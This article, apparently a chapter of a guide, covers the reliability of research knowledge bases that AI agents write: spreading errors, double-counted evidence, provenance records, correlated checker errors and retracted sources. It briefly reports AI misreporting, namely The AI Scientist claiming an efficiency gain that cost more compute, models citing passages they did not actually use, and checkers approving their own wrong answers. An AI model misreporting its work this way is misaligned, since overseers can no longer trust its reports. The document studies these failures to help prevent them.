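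*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined links that agents made while answering open biomedical questions. Two language models judged whether each cited paper's title and abstract supported the claim. One rated 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting it, and the other rated 10.6% that way. Partial support was far more common. For DeepSeek-V4, which made the most citations, one judge rated 41% as full support and 46% as partial support. A knowledge base that offers only "supports" and "contradicts" would overstate nearly half of these links. Wrong links had no detectable association with whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so an otherwise well-grounded page can still have bad links.

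### How one wrong answer spreads through inference

Derived claims can far outnumber the claims an agent extracts from sources. In one biomedical graph, 2,785 extracted assertions yielded 21,373 inferred links. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, worked out how far a single wrong answer spreads through such inferences.

Some programs save model calls by skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. Suppose A, B and C are three records of the same paper. The model correctly answers that A and B match, then wrongly answers that B and C differ. The program infers that A and C also differ, so one wrong answer produces two wrong decisions. The three decisions are consistent with each other, so a check for contradictions won't detect the error.

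The number of wrong pairs depends on how the error splits a group of records. In a group of eight, separating one record from the rest makes seven pairs wrong, while splitting the group in half makes 16 wrong. The order in which the program compares records also matters. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one paper with a model that wrongly answered "different" 10% of the time. The program wrongly separated 17% of pairs when it first compared one record with all the others, and 46% when it made the comparisons in random order.

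Starting with the most similar records did best on real citation records, with 0.85 wrong pairs for each wrong answer, compared with 1.23 when one record came first and 2.31 in random order. In theory, it can do worse than random order because it tends to build long chains. But the small model that answered the questions made fewer mistakes on very similar records, and the advantage disappeared when Gui and Shen redistributed the same number of errors at random. Starting with the most similar records is therefore sensible only if the model gets them right.

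Gui and Shen also studied simple logical rules of the form "if A, then B". When questions are asked in random order and mistakes are rare, skipping some adds almost no error on average. A wrong answer that would change ten facts has a one in ten chance of being accepted, because a correct answer about any of the other nine would rule it out first.

This protection fails when many rules share a premise. Suppose a knowledge base has the rule that if N is a version of M, and M has some property, then N has it too. M has 100 recorded properties, and N, which is actually unrelated to M, has none of them. If the program accepts "N is a version of M", it ends up with 101 wrong facts, including that one. Earlier correct answers often block the mistake, but Gui and Shen's formula still gives an average of about nine wrong facts.

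A research base resembles this setting in that the agent accepts entries one after another, builds on them and seldom goes back. The differences mostly make the base riskier:

- Gui and Shen's rules are strictly valid, whereas "supports" does not carry over from one link to the next. The paper on M may support a review's statement about training methods, and the review may support a policy, but the paper need not say anything about the policy. An agent that infers through such links can go wrong even if every link is right.
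- Their main formulas assume independent errors, but a model may misread similar passages in the same way.
- Agents do not work in random order. If a program follows a chain of implications from its start, a false "yes" at the first step makes every later false statement in the chain come out as true.

A single false merge affects decisions about which records match only for the two entities involved, however many others the knowledge base contains. But a false result can spread further if agents copy it from the merged page into other pages.

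An error stops spreading if the agent checks each fact against its source before using it, as the software company Taktile's agent does with its internal wiki. The checks make runs slower and more expensive. In Taktile's *We gave our agent a memory*, a few selected runs averaged 9 minutes 40 seconds and $2.50 with the checks, compared with 1 minute 19 seconds and $0.98 without them.

### One paper counted as three

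False corroboration occurs when an agent treats repetitions of one piece of evidence as independent support. Its effect is easiest to calculate with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives its odds afterward.

Suppose the claim that M reduces deception starts at odds of 1 to 1, and the paper on M has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If three pages repeat the paper and the agent counts each one as independent evidence, it multiplies the starting odds by 3 three times and gets 27 to 1, or 96%, even though nobody has done another experiment.

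A mislabeled link distorts the odds in the same way. Suppose the failed replication is as strong as the original paper, with a likelihood ratio of one-third. It should bring the odds from 3 to 1 back to even. If the agent records it as support, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Confidence formulas that add a fixed bonus for agreement can produce similar errors.

Models do count this way, even when they have the information to avoid it. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 sets of medical papers, some from the same clinical trial. One set, on the migraine drug erenumab, contained the main report of the STRIVE trial, a later analysis of the same trial, and a report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which paper was independent, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all 30 attempts across three such sets. But when it had to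 weigh the evidence in a separate session, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts.

GPT-5.5 recognized exact repeats, so the problem was with a second paper on the same study. In two further sets, Krishna and colleagues showed the model the trial identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial. The error rate fell from four in five attempts to none, and the model still credited the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time. The sets were few and hand-picked, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

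In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested a simpler form of repetition with older and smaller models. They showed each model news reports of false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
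|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The results for differently worded reports matter most for a knowledge base, because an agent rarely copies a finding word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the wording varied, but was somewhat less likely to accept claims repeated in identical copies. The note made it reject every claim, including true ones, even though it had accepted most claims from a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, when it should have counted the three reports as one.

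Software can't reliably find such repetitions from the text. Metales and colleagues' copy detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. A second test, which looked for new names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles but only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written separate articles from the same source. An agent that writes its own pages can avoid having to detect repetitions by recording which experiment each page relies on.

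Counting every group of related papers as one would be too strict. Two papers from the same laboratory may share a flawed test but use different models, so the second still adds some evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much related reports add in a simple case, where one source issues three reports that agree and each is right 65% of the time. The last column is derived from their figures, assuming even starting odds.

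| Correlation between the reports' errors | Three reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 reports | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 reports | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 report | 65% |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes most of the evidence that additional reports would add, but some remains unless they are pure copies. An instruction to count each source once can therefore make an agent's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly, which moved their answers further from the correct probability when the reports were independent. It is safer to tell the agent what the papers share, such as data, a test or a model, and ask it to discount them accordingly.

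### How citation gave one medical claim unfounded authority

Researchers have also made these mistakes without AI. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibers. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established.

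Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers indexed in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations that supported statements in those papers. These citations formed 220,553 supportive citation paths, or chains of citations that lead from one paper to the next.

Only ten of the main papers in this network had original data on whether the protein and related molecules were present in the muscle. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample has thousands of fibers. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data.

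Greenberg named several kinds of distortion.

| Distortion | Meaning | Case in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The six critical papers received 6% of the citations |
| Amplification | Papers without data cite each other in support | 95% of citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
| Diversion | Authors cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it found none of the protein in three of five patients |
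| Transmutation | A hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the protein appears first |
| Dead-end citation | The cited paper does not address the claim | 9 of 37 citations about the timing of the protein's appearance |
| Back-door invention | Authors present conference abstracts as full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |
| Title invention | A title announces results that the paper does not contain | A paper with no experiment behind its headline finding |

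The three diverted citations alone grew into 7,848 supportive paths over ten years. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold and supportive paths rose 777-fold. Authors stopped mentioning the critical papers, though nobody had refuted them, and those papers had only 28 paths by the end. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the claim, and eight contained citation bias or some form of invention.

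To test whether the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which supportive papers also acknowledged the critical data. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the most authoritative under a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages.

The study shows how the claim gained authority, but it does not test whether the claim is true. Greenberg classified the statements, and a second researcher checked only 17% of the papers. Because Greenberg chose a single claim, the study can't show how many other medical beliefs spread this way.

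### What carries over to agents

Several of these distortions require no motive, so agents can reproduce them. Rewriting a tentative finding so that it sounds certain is a form of transmutation, and many unsupported citations are dead ends. Amplification occurs because wiki pages cite other pages, so one summary can have the same effect as the four reviews.

Citation bias carries over less directly to agents. Greenberg attributes it partly to incentives, since joining the prevailing view can help researchers publish and win grants, and authors have little more to say about a negative result. An agent has no career to advance and can read all ten data papers in one afternoon. If it were given all 242 papers and told to start with the original data, it might well do better than the field did. But an agent that found its sources by following references would mostly reach the four supportive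 papers. *Citing Less Critically* also gives reason to expect less criticism when language models write the citations.

Distortions that took more than a decade to build up in journals could do so within days in a knowledge base, where each ingestion revises many pages. But an operator can correct the whole base, which isn't possible with 242 published papers.

### Links that expose contradictions

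A base without links would avoid some of these errors, but it would also hide disagreements. If the paper on M and the failed replication sit in unlinked notes, nobody may ever compare them. The contradiction check proposed in the comments on Karpathy's text also depends on links, because it saves work by comparing only neighboring pages.

LKM provides some evidence of the benefit. For each of 279 scientific claims, Huang and colleagues retrieved 50 papers with LKM and 50 with the benchmark's standard search. LKM found 818 of the known cases in which a paper supported or contradicted a claim, and the standard search found 443. LKM found 68% of the known contradictions, compared with 47% for the standard search, which works out to about 295 contradictions rather than 206.

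The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the "known" cases came from LKM's own search results, after two models had agreed on them. LKM also found at least one relevant paper for slightly fewer of the claims, 85% compared with 90%. Most importantly, the test compared two different search systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the links, although it shows that searching a base of individual claims can bring up more contrary evidence. Huang and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well LKM sorts its results into supporting and opposing evidence.

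Greenberg's map is a clearer demonstration, because the neglect of the six critical papers was visible only once the citations were laid out as a network. *Micropublications*, a 2014 proposal for recording scientific arguments in machine-readable form, builds on this idea by linking each claim to its supporting statements and, eventually, to the underlying data. The operator of a knowledge base could run a simple version of this check by listing the experiments behind a claim and counting the pages that link to each. For M, the list would show three pages that all lead to one experiment, and a failed replication that no page mentions.

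## Recording and checking where each claim came from

An operator can list the experiments behind a claim only if the entries record their origins. If M's three pages don't, someone must reopen every paper they cite to find out that all three depend on one experiment. A provenance record saves that work and gives a checker a specific source to compare the claim with.

### What a useful record holds

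| Part of the record | Example for the claim about M | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | First version of the paper, with its identifier | Finding out whether the authors have since changed the result |
| Exact passage | The sentence reporting the drop from 20% to 14% | Checking the claim without rereading the paper |
| Agent and model | The agent program, the model version and the person who ran them | Finding every entry by a model that turns out to be unreliable |
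| Step and prompt | Ingestion, with the third version of the summary prompt | Finding every entry that a faulty prompt affected |
| Time | May 14, 2026 | Separating entries written before and after a correction |
| Entries used | None for the summary; two summaries for "M is better than the rival method" | Knowing what to recheck when one entry changes |

The last row matters most for derived claims. The sentence "M is better than the rival method" appears in neither paper, so there is no passage to quote for it. Its record has to list the two summaries the agent compared, and each summary needs its own quoted passage.

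### Page, sentence or claim

The record of sources can cover a whole page, a sentence or a single claim. Suppose M's page has 30 sentences and cites 12 papers. If the record lists sources only for the page as a whole, a reader who doubts that M works across models may have to open all 12 to check.

Linking each sentence to its source narrows the search to one paper, but a sentence can contain more than one claim. For example, "M cut deceptive answers from 20% to 14% and works across models" may link to the original paper, which supports only the first half. Recording the supporting passage for each claim would show that the second half has none.

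Finer records take more work to maintain. When the agent joins two sentences or moves a paragraph, it can leave a link attached to the wrong words. A sensible compromise is to record sources by claim for numbers, comparisons and anything that other entries build on, and by page for background material.

### Standard formats

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes how a result was produced in terms of entities, activities and agents. When a language model reads a paper and writes a summary page for the knowledge base, the paper and the page are entities, ingestion is the activity, and the model and the person running it are agents. Because every record has the same form, a program can trace a saved recommendation back to the summary page and then to the paper.

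Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this is not enough for research agents. PROV records what ran, so a correct summary of M and one that misreads 14% as 4% would have the same kind of record. Rasheed and colleagues propose linking each piece of evidence to each claim, labeling the link "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and scoring how strong any support is.

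A nanopublication is a single assertion packaged with its provenance and attribution so that others can cite it on its own. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, adds to this record the conditions under which the claim holds, the kind of evidence, and a status such as "admitted", "contested" or "retracted". If a model extracted the claim from text, the record also includes the model version and the source passage.

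Zappa's example is two databases that list different sugars at the same position on a protein. They contradict each other if both describe the same tissue and organism, but otherwise both can be right. Likewise, if M succeeds on one model and fails on another, the records of those results conflict only if they leave out the models' names.

Zappa presents this as a research agenda and has no test results. The main risk Zappa identifies is that designers will choose the wrong conditions to record, and the knowledge base will miss real contradictions. Writing such detailed records by hand used to take too much work. Zappa expects extraction by models to make it practical, though the models can also make mistakes in the records.

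### Quotations, audit measures and log lines

The hospital software database built by Duran and colleagues has been tested more thoroughly than any other recent design. The system stores each quotation with the page's address, the retrieval time, and identifiers for the extraction run and prompts. It also saves each rejected relation with the reason for rejecting it, which let the researchers study the system's mistakes without rerunning it.

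A program checks, without using a model, that each quotation appears on the saved page as one unbroken passage. The check was needed because about one quotation in eleven joined two pieces of the page and left out the words between them. The rate was 6% when the model reported one relation at a time and 15% when it reported four to seven. If a quotation mostly matches the page, the program restores the missing words, which in a research wiki could be a qualifier such as "in one model".

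The next table shows what each step did with the proposed relations, judged against the model-written answer key.

| Step | Wrong relations stopped | Correct relations lost |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the whole page when the quotation is incomplete | 108 | 276 |
| Fourteen fixed rules | 78 | 16 |
| Five votes by one model | 1,212 | 1,106 |
| All steps | 1,398 of 1,615 | 1,398 of 4,813 |

The steps together stopped 87% of the wrong relations but also lost 29% of the correct ones. The whole-page reader is mainly meant to find context that the quotation lacks. In this table it rejected more correct relations than wrong ones, but in a separate test on 266 pages, adding it raised the share of correct relations kept from 36% to 81% and the accuracy of the relations kept from 89% to 93%.

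Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for auditing an agent's report claim by claim. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that trace back to a source, and provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims. Contradiction transparency is the share of source conflicts that the report discloses, and audit effort is the time an expert needs to verify a claim. If M's page has ten claims and eight trace to a source, its coverage is 80%. If the only conflict is the failed replication and the page omits it, its contradiction transparency is zero.

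The paper illustrates the measures with one constructed example and does not test them on a system. Two of the measures are also hard to calculate. Soundness requires judging whether each passage supports its claim, and a model can get this wrong. Contradiction transparency requires knowing about every conflict, including those the agent missed.

A strong argument for recording an agent's reasons comes from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes papers. The agent reported that a method made training more efficient, although the method had required 23% more computation and 18% more time. The logs recorded what had run but not why the agent called the result an improvement, so the evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to reconstruct the mistake.

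The wiki template from Saboia Moreira and Sweet uses a simpler record, a log line such as "by: A. Smith via claude-code". The person's name comes from the settings of Git, the version-control program, so the agent does not have to supply it. Each entry is also saved as a separate change, which preserves the history of who added what.

This log line helps an operator find one person's or one agent's entries, but it doesn't identify the passage behind a claim. Only Claude Code has used it in practice so far, so it is untested with different agents writing to the same wiki. The audit that corrected the project's inflated scores depended on saved model responses, which a log line could not have replaced.

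### What a record cannot show

A genuine quotation can fail to support the entry it accompanies. In the hospital software database, 5,950 proposed relations passed the fixed rules, which reject any quotation missing from the page. The page did not support 1,429 of them (24%), according to the answer key. Text matching prevents invented quotations, but a separate check is still needed to judge whether a real quotation supports the entry.

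Good evidence can also look irrelevant out of context. One quotation in the database states that clinicians wanted more licenses than were available, but doesn't name the hospital or the product. The rest of the page identified both, and the recorded relation was correct. A record should include the passage's location so a checker can read the surrounding text.

The source itself may be wrong. If the experiment on M had a faulty test, an exact quotation with complete provenance would still repeat the false result. Duran and colleagues barred their search agent from three aggregator websites because relations from those sites had turned out to be fabricated. Provenance helps identify everything taken from such a site, but only after someone has discovered the problem.

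A model's account of what it relied on may also be untrue. The models in *Cited but Unused* often cited passages for answers they gave from memory. Similarly, an agent filling in a provenance record could write "M reduces deception" from its training data and then search the paper for a sentence to cite as its source.

The reliability of each field in a provenance record depends on whether a program or the model fills it in. A program can reliably record the time, the model version, the prompt and which files the agent opened. The model usually supplies the source passage for a claim and the reason for a decision. The passage can be useful even if the model found it after making the claim, because a reader can check whether it supports the claim. A stated reason is harder to test, so readers should treat it as an explanation the model offered rather than a record of how it reached the decision.

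### Checking by rules

Fixed rules need fewer resources than any other check and give the same result every time. The hospital database's fourteen rules reject entries such as a relation to "hospitals" in general, a person listed as an organization, and a name that appears only inside a web address. Of the 94 relations they rejected, 78 were wrong, but those 78 were only about 5% of the wrong relations they checked.

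A research wiki could require every number in a claim to appear in the stored passage. This check would catch a page that reports 14% as 4%. It would pass "M cut deceptive answers by 14%", because 14% appears in the passage, even though it means something different there. Catching that mistake takes a person or a model that understands the sentence.

### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

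Suppose one model writes 10,000 claims into a knowledge base and 5% of them are wrong. A second model checks them all and catches 80% of the errors, leaving 100. If the second model instead shares half of the first model's errors and never catches those, it misses all 250 of them and 20% of the other 250, so 300 wrong claims remain.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
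| Before checking | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| After one check | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) |
| After another check of the same kind | 20 (0.2%) | 260 (2.6%) |

The last row shows why adding checkers can help less than expected. A second check removes most of what the first one missed if their errors are independent, but if every model makes the same 250 errors, at least 250 will remain however many checks are added.

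Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they do so at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it can be written as:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + overlap × (the smaller rate − *p*₁*p*₂)

The overlap is 0 when the two models' errors are independent and 1 when the less accurate model also makes every error that the more accurate one makes. With error rates of 5% and 20% and an overlap of 0.5, both models are wrong in 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 3% of cases, as in the example.

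In tests on five datasets with 15 open models, the overlap averaged 0.34 for the models' text answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to answer yes. In the example, that would leave 2.4% of claims wrong, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. But the models in these tests judged a fixed set of claims, and the overlap may be larger when one model checks text that another has written.

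Evidence from a task closer to checking citations is no more encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one text supported, contradicted or was neutral toward another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the models' errors is *r*, then *k* models are worth this many independent votes:

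*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine models with a measured error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models should make fewer errors on clear cases. But the panel was only slightly more accurate than its best member (72.0% versus 71.8%), and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel.

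*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models from 21 provider families, shows that neither voting nor choosing a model for each question can succeed when every model is wrong.

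Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. An operator asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example "the paper tested M on one model" and "the paper tested M on more than one model". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the adjustment for answering yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

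### Whether to use a different model

The evidence for using another company's model as the checker is mixed. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. As models became better at solving the problems, they also became more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

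Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from pairing models from different families. They compared pairs using probes, simple programs that read a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

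The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the study by Lu and colleagues, checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems, where a checker can work through the steps again. Checking whether a passage supports a claim involves fewer such steps and is more like judging fixed statements. For a knowledge base, the checker's accuracy probably matters more than who developed it, though if two models are equally accurate, it is still reasonable to choose the one from a different family.

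Models with different names can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had described any connection between the models. The study also found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. An operator should therefore test a proposed pair of models on claims with known answers.

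A model that checks its own work can accept its own errors more readily than another model's, even in a fresh session. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six small vision models questions about medical images and then asked them to judge proposed answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's, even in a fresh session with no indication of who wrote it. At those odds, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

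Even when the models answered again without seeing the proposed answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. After five rounds with their verdicts as feedback, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers on every dataset were wrong and approved, and no more than 6% were correct.

Narrower questions helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues reduced each case to one visible detail that separated the proposed answer from an alternative, and had the model report that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. The study used small models on a difficult visual task, so the rates may not apply to text. But the method is easy to adapt. An operator can hide M's page from the checker, ask it how many models the paper tested instead of whether the page is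 accurate, and compare its answer with the page.

### Whether models favor their own text

A checker might also approve a page because it prefers its own style. Earlier experiments seemed to show this preference, with models acting as judges often choosing their own answers even when another model's were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that many of these judges were just guessing on questions too hard for them.

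One study compared how often a judge model voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between these rates can count as self-preference. On average, uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the preference that earlier methods had measured. Some bias remained, especially in certain models. On one dataset, Gemma 2 9B was still 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answer.

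Models may prefer model-written text in general rather than their own in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 choices between human and model descriptions of products, papers and films. Depending on the model, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was about two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

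The models in that experiment are old, and choosing an appealing description is different from checking a fact. But if newer models have the same preference, switching to another company's checker would not remove it, and a polished summary of M could still have an advantage over the paper's more careful but awkward wording.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes the bias as clearest when models rate the quality of free-form text, and found little or none when models revised their drafts against a check that a program could verify. Asking a model whether a passage contains the number 14% should therefore be safer than asking it for an overall score. For a knowledge base, shared mistakes look like a larger danger than a model's preference for its own style.

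### Expert review and its cost

Bykampadi and colleagues built a system in which each "domain expert" model is responsible for part of the knowledge graph. The model can approve, revise or reject a statement, and the system stores the decision with its reason. A test on 100 scientific documents compared the accepted statements with a standard list of correct ones. Precision is the share of accepted statements that matched the list, and recall is the share of the list that the system recovered.

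| Review | Statements accepted | Precision | Recall | Tokens per proposed statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,881 | 12% | 49% | None |
| One general reviewing agent | 1,599 | 19% | 44% | 123 |
| Domain agents | 1,077 | 24% | 37% | 1,309 |

The domain agents doubled precision but lost about a quarter of the correct statements that the system would have accepted without review. A single general reviewer achieved roughly four-fifths of the improvement in the combined score, F1, with less than a tenth of the review tokens. The single reviewer looks like the better choice for most operators. Both kinds of reviewer ran on the model that had proposed the statements, so they could make the same errors.

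The answer key omits many statements that the documents support, so low precision here does not mean that most accepted statements were false. The blind review is therefore more informative. In it, two people judged each statement against its source, and a third settled disagreements.

At the reported error rates, a person would read about eight statements to find one error after the domain agents' review, and fewer than three without it. As automatic checking improves, a person has to read more statements to find each remaining error.

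Bykampadi and colleagues do not report how long the human review took. If one check takes three minutes, checking all 10,000 claims in the earlier example would take 500 hours. If 300 errors remain and the reader catches them all, that is 1 hour and 40 minutes per error. A single reader is also fallible, since the two reviewers agreed on whether the source supported a statement in only 85% of cases.

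Few operators can have experts read everything, but experts can check a small random sample to estimate how many errors the models share. They can then spend their remaining time on the claims that would do the most damage if wrong. A list of the entries each claim was based on helps identify these claims, because it shows how many other pages depend on the summary of M. Checking that summary takes three minutes, whereas correcting a dozen pages built on it could take much longer.

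## Removing a bad source after its claims have spread

Suppose a journal retracts the paper on method M after the agent has built a dozen pages on it. The retraction notice identifies only the paper, so the operator has to find the entries that depend on it, including the summary page, the comparison with the rival method and the saved recommendation to use M, and decide which still have enough support to stay.

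### Retracted papers remain in use

In medicine, retracted results spread into reviews and guidelines. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials to 847 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials. When they recalculated 3,902 of the combined results without the retracted trials, statistical significance changed in 16.0% and the direction of the effect in 8.4%. They also found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from 68 reviews with distorted conclusions. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

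In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may criticize the paper, and Gracia's attempt to measure how many relied on its results failed a quality check. Gracia also found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

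A model can learn a finding without learning that the journal withdrew it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models described 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted. They rarely described ordinary papers as retracted, but false alarms can be common when an author has many retractions. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, 21 chatbots wrongly flagged an average of almost 18% of the valid papers by one such author.

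Research tools that can search the literature have also done badly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. Depending on the tool, overviews of a paper's topic included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. ChatGPT 5 answered all five test questions correctly for 8 papers, the most of any tool. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, the three tools built for research, didn't manage this for any paper.

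Better retraction data can prevent much of the citing of retracted papers by AI tools. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers in June 2025, all without a warning. By August the company had added retraction data from several sources, and the tool cited five.

The operator of a knowledge base can do the same by looking up every source in a catalogue. The scholarly catalogue OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. That sample came from Retraction Watch's database, which its cofounder doesn't describe as comprehensive, so the result provides little information about retractions missing from both OpenAlex and the database. Publishers also announce problems under different labels, such as "correction" or "expression of concern".

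The operator has to repeat the retraction lookup regularly after ingestion. Half of the retracted trials in the medical study had been in print for more than 21 months before their retraction. The librarian Tay points out a related blind spot in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, where people upload PDFs of retracted papers. The copy of the paper on M in an LLM wiki's source folder will likewise look the same after the retraction as before.

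How to treat a retracted paper's claims also depends on why it was retracted. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A duplicate's result may be sound, but it should no longer count as a second piece of evidence, since the same data appeared elsewhere.

### Deleting too much or too little

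A cleanup can keep entries that have lost their support (leakage) or delete entries that other evidence still supports. The table shows four entries that cite the paper on M.

| Entry | What supports it | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| "M cut deceptive answers from 20% to 14%" | The paper on M | Remove |
| "M is better than the rival method" | The papers on M and the rival, both needed | Remove |
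| Saved recommendation to use M | The two entries above | Remove |
| "Training can make a model less deceptive" | Either paper alone | Keep |

Deleting only the first entry leaves the comparison and the recommendation in place, but deleting all four also removes a claim that the paper on the rival method still supports. Deleting everything would be a mistake in the medical case too, because most of the combined results kept their direction and significance without the retracted trials.

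Computer scientists addressed this problem in the 1970s with truth-maintenance systems. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described programs that store the justifications for each belief. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program follows the stored justifications, drops beliefs that no longer have one and keeps those that have another. In 1986 Johan de Kleer proposed a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. The rule for a cleanup is then simple:

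an entry stays if at least one of its support sets contains nothing that has been withdrawn

The last entry in the table stays because it has two support sets, {paper on M} and {paper on the rival}, and removing one paper leaves the other set intact. The comparison is removed because its only support set, {paper on M, paper on the rival}, requires both papers.

These systems worked because an ordinary program draws each conclusion by a known rule and can record exactly what it used. A language model does not produce such a record unless someone asks for it, and even then the record may be wrong.

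Telling the agent about the retraction and letting it revise the pages is risky, even if that seems easier. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) shows why. In its simplest test, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. If candidate B has both and the user then withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice. Ten open models got such cases right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal should have changed the answer. Many seemed to treat losing one reason for B as a reason against B.

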